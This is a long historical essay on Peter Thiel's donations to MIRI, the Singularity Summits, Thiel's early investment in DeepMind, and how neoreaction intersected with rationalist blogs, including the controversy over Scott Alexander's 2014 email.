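Thiel's donations to MIRI were a small part of his philanthropy but mattered far more to the institute. The Thiel Foundation paid out $7,964,804 in grants in 2014, and 3 per cent of that went to MIRI. That year the foundation also gave $1,616,000 to six young companies through a programme called Breakout Labs, almost exactly as much as MIRI has received from the foundation in total.

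The Seasteading Institute received $216,983 in 2014, slightly less than MIRI. Thiel had backed it since 2008 and explained his interest in seasteading in a 2009 essay for Cato Unbound. Another $100,000 went to the Ayn Rand Institute, which promotes the work of Rand, whose novel *Atlas Shrugged* was on the Extropians' reading list. Inside Philanthropy's *Thiel Foundation* puts the foundation's total gifts to that institute at $400,000 or more.

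Leverage Research, a small research group in Oakland interested in psychology and in how to improve the world, received $400,000 of Thiel's money, considerably more than MIRI did. The group had close social ties to rationalists and effective altruists, so MIRI's accounts alone understate how much of his money reached the rationalist milieu.

Most of the foundation's other grants had nothing to do with AI or libertarianism. It gave $600,000 to the SENS Foundation for research on ageing, $500,000 to Newbigin House of Studies, a Christian centre in San Francisco, and $200,000 to the Human Rights Foundation. Another $728,983 went to recipients including an Anglican church in Canberra, for projects under the name Imitatio. Imitatio supports work on the ideas of René Girard, a French Catholic thinker whom Thiel has often named as an influence.

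The foundation also paid young people to pursue projects outside university. Two of its 2014 fellows became important to AI safety. Christopher Olah, who received $25,000, went on to study how neural networks work internally and co-founded the AI company Anthropic. Vitalik Buterin, who received $29,167, co-founded Ethereum and has since given MIRI $5,411,216, more than three times as much as Thiel gave. Thiel's fellowship is no good reason to count Buterin's donations as Thiel's influence, though a diagram of who funded whom would connect Thiel to MIRI through Buterin.

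None of these records shows what Thiel wanted from the institute. His foundation described the MIRI grant only as a "General Grant", the same words it used for the Ayn Rand Institute and Newbigin House. A speaker biography from SMU, the Dallas university, describes the Thiel Foundation as promoting "freedom in all its forms" and mentions Thiel's support for the Seasteading Institute, the Human Rights Foundation and the Committee to Protect Journalists. It then says he "funds the artificial intelligence research" of the Singularity Institute. Speakers' offices usually supply these biographies. If Thiel's did, his staff were presenting the institute as a place that did AI research, without mentioning any danger from AI.

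These returns also show no sign that Thiel's money bought control. The foundation noted that one of its own officers sat on the board of the recipient of the SENS grant. It noted no such relationship with MIRI, and MIRI's return for 2014 lists six directors and officers, none of whom was Thiel or an officer of his foundation. A large donor can still influence an organisation without a seat on its board, because its staff want further donations.

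### Tlon and Yarvin's messages about Thiel

Yarvin co-founded Tlon in 2013 to develop Urbit, a computing system he had been designing since 2002. Urbit is meant to give every user a personal server with a permanent address, so that people don't have to keep their data and identity with large companies. The addresses form a hierarchy in which 256 "galaxies" issue "stars", which issue about four billion "planets" for individual users. Addresses are private property. Only galaxy owners vote on changes to the system, but planet owners can move their planets to a different star. Yarvin had proposed a similar arrangement for governments, with exit in place of voting, although many engineers might like the network without wanting to be governed that way.

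Tlon's early investors included the venture capital firms Founders Fund, which Thiel co-founded, and Andreessen Horowitz. Together they reportedly invested $1.1 million. An investment is weaker evidence of sympathy than a donation of the same size, because the investor hopes to make a profit and may not care what the founder believes. Founders Fund also invests other people's money alongside its partners' own. Still, by 2013 Yarvin was publicly known to be Mencius Moldbug, so anyone checking the company's founder could have found his politics. The investment alone cannot show whether the investors liked his ideas, put up with them or thought them irrelevant to the software.

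Yarvin claimed much more. Shortly after the November 2016 presidential election, he exchanged messages with Milo Yiannopoulos, then an editor at the right-wing website Breitbart. BuzzFeed News published parts of the exchange in October 2017. Yarvin wrote that he had been "coaching" Thiel and had watched the election at Thiel's house. He called Thiel "fully enlightened" but careful about how he played it. "Enlightened" presumably refers to the Dark Enlightenment, Land's name for neoreaction.

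These are Yarvin's claims about another man's beliefs, made in a private conversation with someone he may have wanted to impress. They are fairly good evidence that he and Thiel knew each other socially by 2016, since a party would be an odd thing to invent, but poor evidence of what Thiel thought. In a 2023 interview with The Atlantic, however, Thiel said he did not think Yarvin's programme would work and expected it to end up looking like Xi Jinping's China or Vladimir Putin's Russia. As a public figure, Thiel had reasons to be discreet, but he was at least describing his own opinion.

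The messages were written after Thiel had stopped being an important funder of MIRI, and the parts about him that BuzzFeed published concern politics, not MIRI. They are evidence about Thiel and Yarvin. To treat them as evidence about MIRI, someone would have to show that Thiel had adopted Yarvin's views before 2015 and had either given to MIRI because of those views or asked it for something in return.

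### What a common funder proves

In 2014 the foundation gave grants to both the Ayn Rand Institute and Newbigin House of Studies. Rand was a militant atheist who condemned the Christian ideal of self-sacrifice, and Newbigin House teaches Christianity, so sharing a funder is not a good sign that two organisations agree with each other. Thiel evidently found something of value in each one's beliefs separately, and the same could be true of MIRI and Seasteading, or of MIRI and Tlon.

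A common funder is still some evidence of what the groups shared, because funders choose whom to support. Many of the groups Thiel supported hoped to bypass existing institutions, such as governments, universities or the medical profession, and to achieve something that most experts thought impossible or odd. This was true to varying degrees of the eight groups at his 2010 event, which included the Seasteading Institute, the Singularity Institute and Humanity Plus (the new name of the World Transhumanist Association), but also the Santa Fe Institute, a respected centre for research on complex systems. Their common trait is better described as a willingness to attempt unlikely projects than as a political programme, and it helps explain why one donor found them all appealing.

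People who depend on the same donor can also meet at his events, hear about one another's work and perhaps become more reluctant to criticise him. Tax returns cannot show whether this happened, so answering that question requires looking at guest lists, speakers and staff. The Singularity Summit, the institute's conference, is the obvious place to look because Thiel helped to found it.

The known records do not show that Thiel attached political conditions to his gifts, or that the institute told him it shared his politics when it asked for money. Either would make the evidence much stronger. The records also show no public change of position soon after a large gift, which would have been some evidence too. Karnofsky's notes cover the institute's plans in some detail at the time when it depended most on Thiel, and they do not discuss libertarianism or forms of government. The staff talked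 about decision theory, academic papers, a training programme in rationality and the cost of an AI project.

### Thiel's account of the break

In a speech at the Oxford Union, a debating society, in January 2023, Thiel explained why he had lost faith in the institute. He recalled that its members had expected to build an artificial general intelligence, meaning an AI at least as capable as people in all areas, and to make sure it was friendly. Around 2015, he said, he realised that they did not seem to be working very hard on this any more and had become more pessimistic. He compared what the group had become to a camp at Burning Man, the festival in the Nevada desert, and said it had gone from transhumanist to "Luddite" in fifteen years.

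Thiel said that a post published on April Fools' Day 2022 finally confirmed this for him. In it Yudkowsky announced, with an unclear degree of irony, that MIRI's new strategy was to help humanity "die with dignity", because he thought humanity was very unlikely to survive advanced AI. The post appeared seven years after the period Thiel was describing, so it could have confirmed his opinion but not caused the break.

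Part of this account matches what the institute said while he was donating. In 2011 its staff told Karnofsky that their mission was "to ensure that FAI [friendly AI] gets built before UFAI [unfriendly AI]". They were trying to lay the groundwork for a team that could do this, which they thought might eventually cost several million dollars a year. MIRI now calls for a worldwide halt, which is a very different plan, and a donor who had paid for the earlier one could reasonably feel that it had become a different organisation.

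The institute was worried about the dangers of AI from the start of Thiel's support, or very close to it. The announcement of the 2007 matching drive, as quoted by Fight Aging!, described the institute's purpose as confronting "the opportunity and the risk" of powerful AI. In 2011 the staff told Karnofsky they were reluctant to seek patents or develop commercial products, because spreading knowledge that helped people build general AI could work "directly against our mission". Karnofsky told them he thought this was the wrong decision. So the institute was already holding back technology out of caution in a year when Thiel supplied about a third of its donations.

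The institute was not building much AI in 2011 either. Yudkowsky was turning his blog posts on rationality into two books. The institute's president, Michael Vassar, wanted to assemble a panel of experts to make sense of the scientific literature on subjects like diet. Other staff were writing papers or running a visitors' programme. Thiel's complaint that the institute was not working hard on general AI would have been at least as fair in 2011 as in 2015, yet his foundation gave it another $250,000 in 2014. Perhaps he was patient, or did not follow the work closely. He may also have been describing the past in light of what he had come to believe by 2023.

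The largest change was in the institute's hopes. It had always thought a carelessly built superintelligence could be disastrous, but for years it believed a small team might build a safe one first. As it lost that belief, the same fear led it to conclude that everyone should be stopped from building one. Thiel attributed the break to this disagreement about technology rather than to ordinary politics, and he did not accuse the institute of having turned against libertarians or neoreactionaries.

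His objection later became more political. In a 2024 conversation with the economist Tyler Cowen, Thiel argued that people who worry about existential risks, which could destroy humanity or permanently ruin its future, overlook the risk of a totalitarian world state. Fear of other dangers, including AI, might lead people to accept such a state in exchange for safety. This is an old libertarian concern, and Yudkowsky had opposed legal restrictions on technology in 2001. MIRI's call for a worldwide halt would require governments to monitor AI development in every country capable of it, so Thiel was describing a real drawback of the policy, though a treaty on computer chips would fall far short of a world government.

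In September 2025 Thiel began a series of four private lectures in San Francisco on the Antichrist, the deceiver who in Christian tradition gains power over the world before its end. The Washington Post and The Guardian reported on them from recordings. Thiel said that people in earlier centuries might have imagined the Antichrist as an evil scientist, but in the twenty-first century it would be a Luddite who wanted to stop all science. He gave the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky as examples. MIRI updated its donor list seven months later and still put his foundation first among the past contributors "who helped get us to where we are today".

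## Staff lists and conference programmes

### The Singularity Summits

The institute held seven Singularity Summits between 2006 and 2012, the first at Stanford and the others in San Francisco, San Jose and New York. It founded the conference with Thiel and Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who had popularised the idea of the singularity. MIRI's *Singularity Summit*, a page listing the talks, describes the conference as a joint production with Singularity University. Kurzweil also co-founded the university, and Google and NASA had both funded it, according to The Independent's *Revenge of the nerds*.

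Thiel helped pay for the Summits, but it isn't clear how much he spent. Hal Hodson's *DeepMind and Google* describes him only as the billionaire who funded the conference. Attendees also paid. *Machine Intelligence* (Myers 2009), published in Forbes, reported that more than 800 people came to the 2009 Summit in New York, where a weekend ticket cost $498. At full price, 800 tickets would have brought in about $398,000, equal to 63 per cent of the institute's gross receipts that year. Some people presumably got in free or at a discount, but ticket sales were probably an important part of the institute's income.

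Thiel spoke at four of the seven Summits, mostly about finance, economics and technology. In 2009 he asked the audience to vote on which of seven scenarios worried them most. According to a report by Ronald Bailey, reproduced on the web page *Singularity Summit 2009*, the choices included murderous robots, bioterrorism, runaway global warming and a "one-world totalitarian state". The last was that the singularity would take too long to happen, which Hodson writes was Thiel's own greatest fear. Thiel's list included a world state fifteen years before he discussed that danger with Cowen.

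The 2009 programme is on the same web page and gives most of the speakers' affiliations. It lists 26 people, not counting the panels. The table sorts them by main occupation, though a few could go in more than one row.

| Background | Speakers | Number |
|---|---|---|
| AI and computing | Arel, Drescher, Goertzel, Hutter, Schmidhuber | 5 |
| Physics, chemistry and mathematics | Benford, Nagy, Nielsen, Seeman, Wolfram | 5 |
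| Brain science and psychology | Boyden, Hameroff, Koene, Marcus | 4 |
| The Singularity Institute or Bostrom's institute | Salamon, Sandberg, Vassar, Yudkowsky | 4 |
| Economics | Dickens, Hanson | 2 |
| Futurism and longevity | de Grey, Kurzweil | 2 |
| Journalism and internet rights | Templeton, Wolf | 2 |
| Philosophy | Chalmers | 1 |
| Investment | Thiel | 1 |

Thiel had called himself a libertarian in his Cato Unbound essay that April, and Yudkowsky had advertised his Libertarian vote ten years earlier. Adding Hanson, whose politics are less clear, makes three out of 26, or 12 per cent. The true share could be higher, because speakers on subjects such as chemistry had no particular reason to mention how they voted. The conference was not about politics. KurzweilAI's announcement, *Ray Kurzweil and David Chalmers to Headline Singularity Summit 2009*, promised some public policy, but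 none of the talk titles mentions government. Hanson's talk on how society identifies experts probably came closest. A critical observer for The New Atlantis (2009) found most of the first day's talks "rather dry and technical".

The organisers also invited people who disagreed with one another. In 2006 the speakers included Max More, the founder of the Extropians, and Bill McKibben, an environmentalist who had written a book against genetically enhancing people. In 2008 the science journalist John Horgan, who doubted that anyone would soon understand the brain well enough to copy it, debated the singularity with Kurzweil. In 2011 the economist Tyler Cowen and the institute's president, Michael Vassar, debated Cowen's theory that technological progress had slowed.

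The speakers also disagreed about politics. James Hughes, who thought transhumanists needed the state, spoke in 2007 and took part in a discussion with Yudkowsky. Goertzel, who had attacked the Extropians' libertarianism in 2000, spoke at every Summit from 2007 to 2010. Speakers' politics cannot be inferred from the programmes, since Hughes and More both appear in them, though they had spent years on opposite sides of the argument over the state. More did not accept the conference's premise, and told The Independent in 2010 that he was not a singularitarian because the idea relied too much on a single method of forecasting.

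An invitation shows that the organisers thought someone worth hearing, and repeated invitations show a closer relationship. Kurzweil appeared at all seven Summits. Neither Yarvin nor Land is on MIRI's list for any year.

### How DeepMind met its first investor

The most consequential meeting at a Summit was between Demis Hassabis and Thiel, in San Francisco in August 2010. Hassabis, a London neuroscientist who had been a chess prodigy and video game designer, gave a talk on how to build an artificial general intelligence. He argued that researchers should copy how the brain processes information, without reproducing all its wiring. His opening slide was the first public mention of DeepMind, a company he was about to found. According to Hodson, Hassabis had spent a year trying to get invited, and the lecture was an "alibi" for getting a minute with Thiel.

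The organisers had borrowed Thiel's apartment for a reception before the conference. Business Insider's *DeepMind's cofounder Demis Hassabis is a chess champion who landed funding* (2023), which summarises a New York Times report, describes what was probably the same party. Hassabis knew that Thiel loved chess, so instead of pitching his company straight away, he talked about the bishop and the knight, which players count as equal in value despite their different strengths. Thiel agreed to meet Hassabis and his co-founders, Mustafa Suleyman and Shane Legg, the next day. Legg also spoke at the Summit about how to measure intelligence.

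Thiel put in £1.4 million (about $2.25 million) of the £2 million that DeepMind raised, which was more than his foundation has ever given MIRI. The investment fund of Jaan Tallinn, another MIRI donor, later joined the second and third rounds and ended up with about 1 per cent of the company, according to a correction under the post *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*.

Google bought DeepMind in January 2014 for $600 million, according to Hodson, and early investors made a return of 5,000 per cent. On Thiel's £1.4 million, that would be a profit of about £70 million. Two years later DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat one of the world's best players at the board game Go, which many researchers had not expected for another decade.

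An institute that feared badly designed AGI had thus helped DeepMind, which wanted to build AGI, find its first large investor. DeepMind might have found the money elsewhere, but not easily. Hassabis recalled in 2017 that Thiel had never invested outside the United States and thought it almost impossible to create a successful technology company anywhere but Silicon Valley.

Politics had very little to do with this. In the published accounts, Hassabis won Thiel over with chess and a plan for AI. The plan appealed to Thiel partly because he believed, as he had told the 2009 Summit, that the world needed new technology to avoid economic decline, but a socialist could believe that too. Hassabis was also largely unconvinced by the conference's ideas. He told The Independent that he was interested in the singularity but found it "a bit Californian", and he thought AI was still very far from being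 dangerous.

The founders later worried about who would control an AGI. Hodson, citing an anonymous source, reports that before the sale they and Google signed an agreement that would put any AGI the founders built under an ethics board, so that Google could not simply take charge of it. Libertarians would have no objection to a private contract like this, but people who aren't libertarians could want one too.

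### Anissimov, Vassar and Friedman

Michael Anissimov is the clearest case of overlap between the institute's staff and neoreaction. He was the institute's media director and helped to organise the Summits from 2009 to 2012, according to *Michael Anissimov*, a LessWrong entry that he helped to write. By late 2013 he was publishing on More Right, a neoreactionary site he had founded with friends. Yudkowsky publicly objected to the name, a pun on LessWrong. Anissimov's articles there included a statement of the premises of reactionary thought and a two-part Q&A in favour of monarchy.

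His last dated work for the institute is the Summit of October 2012, and his known political activity came after it. The LessWrong entry does not say when he left, so the two may have overlapped by a few months. He is also unlikely to have become a monarchist overnight, so he may have held some of these views while still at the institute. The dates alone can't show whether his colleagues knew.

The four Summits that Anissimov helped to organise had no prominent neoreactionary speaker, though they would have been a good place to promote neoreaction if he had used his job to do so. His roles as media director and conference organiser could have given him some influence over how the organisation presented itself and who spoke. The last of the four featured the psychologist Steven Pinker, whose view that violence has fallen over the centuries, partly because of democracy, is close to the opposite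 of what Anissimov went on to publish.

Michael Vassar was more senior, but his politics were much less visible. The Singularity Institute (2009) named him as its president in a July press release, and he still held the post when Karnofsky interviewed the staff in early 2011. At the 2009 Summit he chaired a panel with Thiel, Yudkowsky and the longevity researcher Aubrey de Grey, and asked them when they had first realised they wanted to change the world. According to The New Atlantis, Thiel answered that he had wanted to be an entrepreneur from a young age, and that once he heard of the singularity it was natural to get on board and "save the world".

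In 2012, after his presidency, Vassar co-founded MetaMed with Tallinn, using start-up money from Thiel. The company, which closed in 2015, searched the medical literature for paying patients. It resembled the expert panel on subjects like diet that Vassar had wanted to set up at the institute. MetaMed and the institute were linked by shared staff and funding, and these ties show that Thiel was willing to back the institute's former president in something unrelated to AI. MetaMed's work was not political, however, and neither the company nor Vassar's title is evidence that he was a libertarian or a neoreactionary.

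Patri Friedman, the seasteader, was openly political throughout, so the question of timing hardly arises. But he is not on MIRI's list of Summit speakers, and his known ties to the institute are a shared funder and some shared venues. The Seasteading Institute and the Singularity Institute both took part in Thiel's fundraising event of December 2010. The guests included someone from outside this milieu, who worked for a nonprofit that develops technology for social causes and described the evening in Benetech's *Breakthrough Philanthropy* (2010).

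Friedman also wrote on LessWrong, where he complained in 2010 that the site was an enjoyable distraction for readers who ought to be improving their lives. Unlike Anissimov, he had held his political views all along, and he never worked at the Singularity Institute.

### The Hanson and Moldbug debate, January 2010

Yarvin's best-documented appearance among these people was at a conference of the Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology. On 16 January 2010, at a reception in Palo Alto for the institute's senior associates, he debated Hanson about futarchy, Hanson's proposal to let betting markets choose government policies. *This weekend* (Peterson, 2010) told online viewers that the webcast would not include the debate, but a recording went online later.

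In *The Hanson-Moldbug debate* (Moldbug 2010), Yarvin wrote that the idea for the debate had probably come from a "Dr. Hall", who suggested it to Hanson, who suggested it to him. This was presumably J. Storrs Hall, then Foresight's president. Hanson and Yarvin had already argued online. In *Reply to Moldbug*, Hanson called Yarvin's critique of futarchy "confused and rambling" but answered it because Yarvin seemed to have "passion and potential".

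Many people at the conference also belonged to the AI-risk community's circle. Hall and Christine Peterson had spoken at Singularity Summits. Brad Templeton, a speaker at the 2009 Summit, asked Yarvin for an example, which Yarvin had trouble supplying. Yudkowsky also attended. *Foresight 2010*, an investor's blog post (Peter 2010), describes a lunch on the Sunday at which Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about whether minds with a single set of goals would do better than minds with conflicting ones.

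The event did give Yarvin access to prominent researchers. He wrote that he had lunch the next day with Ralph Merkle and Robert Freitas, two leading nanotechnology researchers, and that when they dismissed his doubts about their field he "moved on to royalism". He thought Merkle was a quick pupil. Merkle might have described the conversation differently, and even if he understood the argument for monarchy, that doesn't mean he agreed with it.

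Hanson and Hall were willing to give an opponent of democracy an audience, and they apparently expected the evening to be fun. But the debate did not bring Hanson closer to Yarvin's politics. In *My Moldbug Debate*, Hanson later complained that no data could change Yarvin's belief in rulers with "iron fists and complete discretion", and asked what more one could say to such a person. Peter, whose blog describes him as "somewhat libertarian", was not won over either, and wrote of Yarvin's "superstitions about markets". The Singularity Institute did not host the debate and never put Yarvin on its own programme.

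### The effective altruism summit of 2013

By 2013 the AI-risk community had begun to meet with effective altruists, a newer movement that tries to find the ways of doing the most good. Leverage Research, which Thiel's foundation would fund the following year, organised the movement's first summit, from 30 June to 6 July. Morgan's daily account, *Effective Altruism Summit*, describes sharing a house in the San Francisco Bay Area with 75 other people. Eight organisations introduced themselves on the first day, including MIRI and Leverage as well as 80,000 Hours, which gives career advice, and Effective Animal Activism.

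The philosopher Peter Singer spoke by video link that evening. Thiel came in person the next evening. Morgan noted that he had funded some of the groups there, so those groups shared a funder as well as a venue. Karnofsky took questions later in the week, and Yudkowsky also attended. The event returned on a larger scale in 2014, and in 2015 it became EA Global, a series of conferences in San Francisco, Oxford and Melbourne.

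Thiel argued that the world needed new technology, which he called going "from 0 to 1", more than it needed globalisation, by which he meant copying useful existing technologies, or going "from 1 to many". This was an awkward message for his audience because, taken literally, it put the movement's model charity in the less valuable category. In Morgan's notes on Singer's talk, the example of a charity that demonstrably works is the Against Malaria Foundation, which hands out bed nets, an existing technology, to more people.

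Morgan, a former executive director of Singer's charity The Life You Can Save, asked Thiel why technological progress was good, since it had also led to factory farming and the suffering of enormous numbers of animals. By Morgan's account, Thiel replied that moving resources from globalisation to technology would benefit everyone, including people in poor countries, which did not answer the point about animals. MIRI's staff also had reason to ask this question, because of their fears about AI.

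## What was said about neoreaction on the rationalist blogs

Yarvin argued with rationalists online well before he debated Hanson in Palo Alto. In 2007 and 2008 he often commented on Overcoming Bias as Mencius, and some readers who later moved to LessWrong knew him from there.

Yarvin also attacked the rationalists' use of Bayes' theorem, a formula for how much a piece of evidence should change the probability of a belief. Yudkowsky and his readers treated it as the standard that good reasoning should approximate. Yarvin accepted that the formula was true, but he thought people had too little capacity for formal analysis to rely on it, and he distrusted anyone who offered a formula as a substitute for judgement. He wrote that if he had to choose a dictator of the world knowing only that one candidate was an orthodox Bayesian and the other an orthodox Catholic, he would choose the Catholic.

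Yarvin gave the example of someone who draws balls from an urn of red and blue ones, secretly puts back every red ball and shows only the blue. Yarvin argued that a Bayesian would conclude that the urn was full of blue balls, and that nothing in the formula would prompt the Bayesian to check for a trick.

LessWrong members who discussed the passage gave the obvious answer that a competent Bayesian would have allowed for cheating. Suppose the observer knows that half the balls are red and thinks there is a 1 per cent chance that the man is hiding them. Ten blue balls in a row are certain if he is cheating but have only one chance in 1,024 if he is honest, so the probability of cheating rises to about 91 per cent. But an observer who had given cheating zero probability would still give it zero after a thousand blue balls. One member conceded that practical calculations always leave out possibilities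 in this way. Another pointed out that the statisticians Cosma Shalizi and Andrew Gelman had made much the same complaint, and wanted researchers to test the whole model against the data as well. Yarvin had found a real difficulty, though statisticians already knew about it, and people could take him seriously on this without sympathising with monarchy.

### Politics on LessWrong

Yudkowsky brought SL4's dislike of political cheering to the blogs. He called politics "the mind-killer" because people who argue about it tend to stop looking for the truth and start defending their side. LessWrong members mostly enforced this norm by downvoting comments and sending political questions to the open threads, where people could raise any topic, but the site never banned politics. In 2012 one member apologised for "trolling" and "ideological aggression" but stood by the ideas and accepted that others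 would downvote the comments.

The norm worked better against party politics than against neoreaction. Praise for the Democrats is obviously partisan, but a remark that democracy isn't that great can pass for a general observation about society. One member used this to explain why the site's few Moldbug readers seemed more numerous than they were. They stood out because they kept questioning assumptions that other people did not regard as political.

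In late 2012 someone asked on LessWrong why Moldbug was so popular there. Many replies disputed that he was. Others suggested that members remembered him from Overcoming Bias, that they liked contrarians, or that his essays were "insight porn". The person who asked soon admitted mistaking a small but noticeable minority for a consensus.

Moldbug had defenders in the thread, who were most convinced by his account of what neoreactionaries call the Cathedral. He argued that voters hold power in a democracy but get many of their opinions from schools and the media. Schools and the media favour policies that increase their own influence, so public opinion drifts in that direction without anyone needing to conspire. According to Moldbug, this drift is what people call the left, and only an end to democracy could stop it.

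Critics in the thread thought Yarvin had left out too much. One noted that American courts had begun to rule in favour of civil rights as early as 1917, and that conservatives had since built their own academic movement and put its judges on the bench. Another pointed out that Yarvin relied on people's freedom to leave to keep an absolute ruler honest, but did not explain why a ruler who allowed no other remedy would let them leave. This is probably the most serious problem with his alternative.

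Yudkowsky's criticism was that politics had "mindkilled" Yarvin, who could not separate how things are from how they ought to be. He later added a note at the top of the thread saying that Moldbug was not popular on LessWrong, since only 30 of 1,195 people in the site's 2012 survey had called themselves reactionary or Moldbuggian. If that share was higher than in the general population, he thought Moldbug's old audience from Overcoming Bias explained it. He could not remember anyone else discussing Moldbug on the site in the previous year or so. He added the note because the thread had reached the first page of Google's results for Moldbug's name and, he said, "sloppy / agenda-promoting journalists" were pretending that Moldbug had a following there. As the site's founder, Yudkowsky had an obvious interest in denying this, but the survey count does not depend on his memory or motives.

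In 2014 another member asked neoreactionaries why they had accepted the movement's premises. One had become a conservative out of disgust with Massachusetts Democrats. Another had read liberal philosophers critically and decided that traditions do not restrict people's freedom, because people are born into them and could not make choices without them. A third had first read work on race and heredity, including *The Bell Curve* (1994), which proposed a link between race and IQ, and could find nobody to discuss it with. Then someone on LessWrong linked to Moldbug, whose theory of progressive opinion seemed to explain why the subject was taboo. So the site led at least one person to neoreaction, though this reader was already close to its views.

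One participant noticed that comments beginning "I am not a neoreactionary, but..." seemed to outnumber those by actual neoreactionaries. Several people wished the thread did not exist, and one promised to post no more than one comment a month on the subject. A commenter, evidently Alexander, described a vicious circle. He said that LessWrong had about ten neoreactionaries, but when somebody linked the site with neoreaction, people came there to ask about it, and their discussions led more people to make the link. He suggested that people discuss it in the open threads on Slate Star Codex instead, since he was already too tarnished to escape the association.

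Some neoreactionaries had by then given up on LessWrong because, according to a sympathiser, it was a poor place to discuss anything politically incorrect. The sympathiser thought the site's attitude to politics helped social cohesion but harmed reasoning, because politics had already corrupted many of the assumptions that people started from. The sympathiser also wrote that neoreaction's leaders now included rationalists, and predicted that more would follow once they got over their sense that it was absurd. The sympathiser gave no names or numbers for either the departures or the rationalist leaders. The complaint about LessWrong is at least consistent with how members tried to contain the subject.

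### Alexander's two posts of 2013

Alexander wrote about neoreaction at much greater length than Yudkowsky. In March 2013 he published "Reactionary Philosophy in an Enormous, Planet-Sized Nutshell", which put the reactionary case as persuasively as he could before he tried to refute it. One passage, quoted by the pseudonymous writer segyges in *The Scott Alexander Email*, contains an argument about punishment. Very gentle prisons, like Norway's, are humane and effective but expensive. Corporal punishment is also humane and effective, the argument goes, presumably because it is soon over. Most countries' prisons fall between the two, and are both cruel to prisoners and destructive to society. Alexander added that some reactionaries argued about war in the same way, and asked what would have happened if the United States had dropped a nuclear bomb on Hanoi.

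A reader could not tell from such a passage how much of it Alexander believed. His second post, a 30,000-word rebuttal titled *The Anti-Reactionary FAQ*, seemed to settle the question. Alexander (2013) published it on 20 October 2013, and many of the claims it rebutted came from Michael Anissimov, by then a former media director of the Singularity Institute.

Anissimov had pointed out that recorded crime had risen tenfold in a century, as one would expect if modern government were failing. Alexander replied that the homicide rate had stayed fairly constant. Murders are hard to overlook, whereas thefts can easily go unreported or unrecorded, so the most likely explanation for the rise is that a larger share of crimes is now recorded.

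A blogger answered that better medicine had hidden the violence, because many victims who would once have died now survive and the police record an assault instead of a murder. Alexander quotes the blogger's figures in *Malicious Streetlight Effects Vs. "Directional Correctness"*: aggravated assault was up 750 per cent since 1931, and without medical progress the murder rate would have risen by at least 4,000 per cent. The reply is clever because it undermines the one statistic that Alexander had trusted. But the two figures are hard to reconcile if they cover the same period. If the only other change was that doctors saved more victims, murders without that medical progress should have risen by about 750 per cent, like assaults. The assault figure also depends on reporting, which was the original problem.

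Alexander has since returned to the subject in *Record Low Crime Rates Are Real, Not Just Reporting Bias*, where he argues that the United States may recently have had the lowest murder rate in its history, and that neither unreported crime nor better medicine explains this. His argument does not settle what happened between 1931 and 2013, but it is hard to reconcile with the view that democracy makes crime rise without end.

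Alexander also cited North Korea, which has an absolute ruler, has twice passed power from father to son, and is far poorer and less free than democratic South Korea. Neoreactionaries' answer was that communists had founded the regime. Yarvin classed communism, fascism and democracy together as "demotist", because in all of them groups compete for power by recruiting supporters. In a passage that Astral Codex Ten quotes, he described totalitarianism as democracy in its "most malignant form". By that definition, North Korea counts against democracy. This answer makes the theory very hard to test, because a defender can reclassify almost any modern dictatorship that turns out badly as demotist.

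Anissimov replied to the rebuttal. Yarvin's response disappointed people who had hoped for a proper exchange between him and Alexander. Neoreactionaries also complained that Alexander had treated them all as followers of Anissimov, and in March 2014 he added a note saying the complaint seemed reasonable. He wrote that he no longer endorsed every statement in the rebuttal and that its first section, on whether society was getting worse, was weaker than it should be, but he still thought many of the conclusions were correct. The blog post *Learning from History* called Alexander "a first-rate mind" with a shockingly weak understanding of history, and said every prominent neoreactionary had the same weakness.

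### The email of February 2014

A private email has since changed how many people read these posts. In February 2021 the New York Times published an article on Slate Star Codex that Alexander considered a smear. In *Statement on New York Times Article*, he objected that the newspaper had implied he agreed with Charles Murray, co-author of *The Bell Curve*, about race. He wrote that he had agreed with Murray only on an unrelated point, that poor people needed a guaranteed income more than lessons in programming. He called Murray's views on race offensive and the implication a "weirdly brazen type of falsehood". He also wrote that he was a Democrat who had voted for Joe Biden, and that he had published a 30,000-word condemnation of one of the right-wing figures in the article.

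Topher Brennan, who knew Alexander slightly through the internet, thought this was dishonest. In response, he published an email that he said Alexander had sent him on 20 February 2014, four months after the rebuttal. *Scott Alexander Siskind & Slate Star Codex* (2024), a critical blog post, reproduces Brennan's explanation. Brennan wrote that the newspaper had never claimed that Alexander endorsed the far right, but that readers might infer that he was more sympathetic to it than he admitted, and that "the inference is correct".

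In the email, Alexander tried to persuade Brennan that neoreactionaries were worth reading. His first reason was that "HBD is probably partially correct or at least very non-provably not-correct". HBD stands for "human biodiversity", a name that proponents use for the claim that human populations differ genetically in traits such as intelligence. Critics call it race science. Alexander linked to a long article on the gap in average IQ scores between black and white Americans, which argued that the gap was probably to a large extent hereditary. He asked Brennan never to tell anyone he had said this, and wrote that if Brennan did, he would probably leave the internet or seek "some sort of horrible revenge". (He may have been joking about the revenge.)

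He was less respectful of the movement as a whole, which he said produced "a vast stream of garbage with occasional nuggets of absolute gold". His examples of the gold included the tenfold rise in crime, some history of the Second World War, and the argument for corporal punishment from his March post, which he now endorsed as his own view. He had also voted down a LessWrong comment about political bias in universities that he thought "correct and important", because he did not want it on the site.

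Alexander gave several motives for writing about neoreaction. His blog got about five times as many visits and new followers when he wrote about it or about gender. He wanted neoreactionaries to keep their criticisms "of class and of social justice" and to drop their talk of monarchy, feudalism and traditional gender roles. He hoped to spread "the good parts of Reactionary thought", and thought he could do this best by criticising the stupid parts while mentioning what he appreciated. He wrote that becoming a reactionary himself would be stupid and would make him less able to reach other readers. He also enjoyed the company of some neoreactionary commenters on his blog.

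The email is probably genuine, although nobody has independently authenticated it. It links to a LessWrong open thread for 18 to 24 February 2014, which fits the date, but a forger could have added that link. David Thorstad, a philosopher who writes a blog critical of effective altruism, looked for a credible denial by anyone and found none. He also asked Alexander, who declined to comment. The writer Kiera Havens, quoted in the 2024 blog post, says that Alexander posted a categorical denial on another of his websites. Thorstad reports that Alexander has disowned some other comments attributed to him, so Havens may have meant that statement.

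Readers disagree about whether the email contradicts what Alexander wrote in public. segyges thinks it proves that he lied about his beliefs, and that he attacked neoreaction to promote it. segyges argues that the links leave no doubt that Alexander believed black Americans were genetically less intelligent on average, and that his request for secrecy shows he was hiding this belief. A defender in the LessWrong discussion *Human Biodiversity Part 4: Astral Codex Ten* accused Thorstad of treating the email as an endorsement of all of neoreaction, and argued that someone who finds a few nuggets in an endless stream of garbage has not endorsed the garbage.

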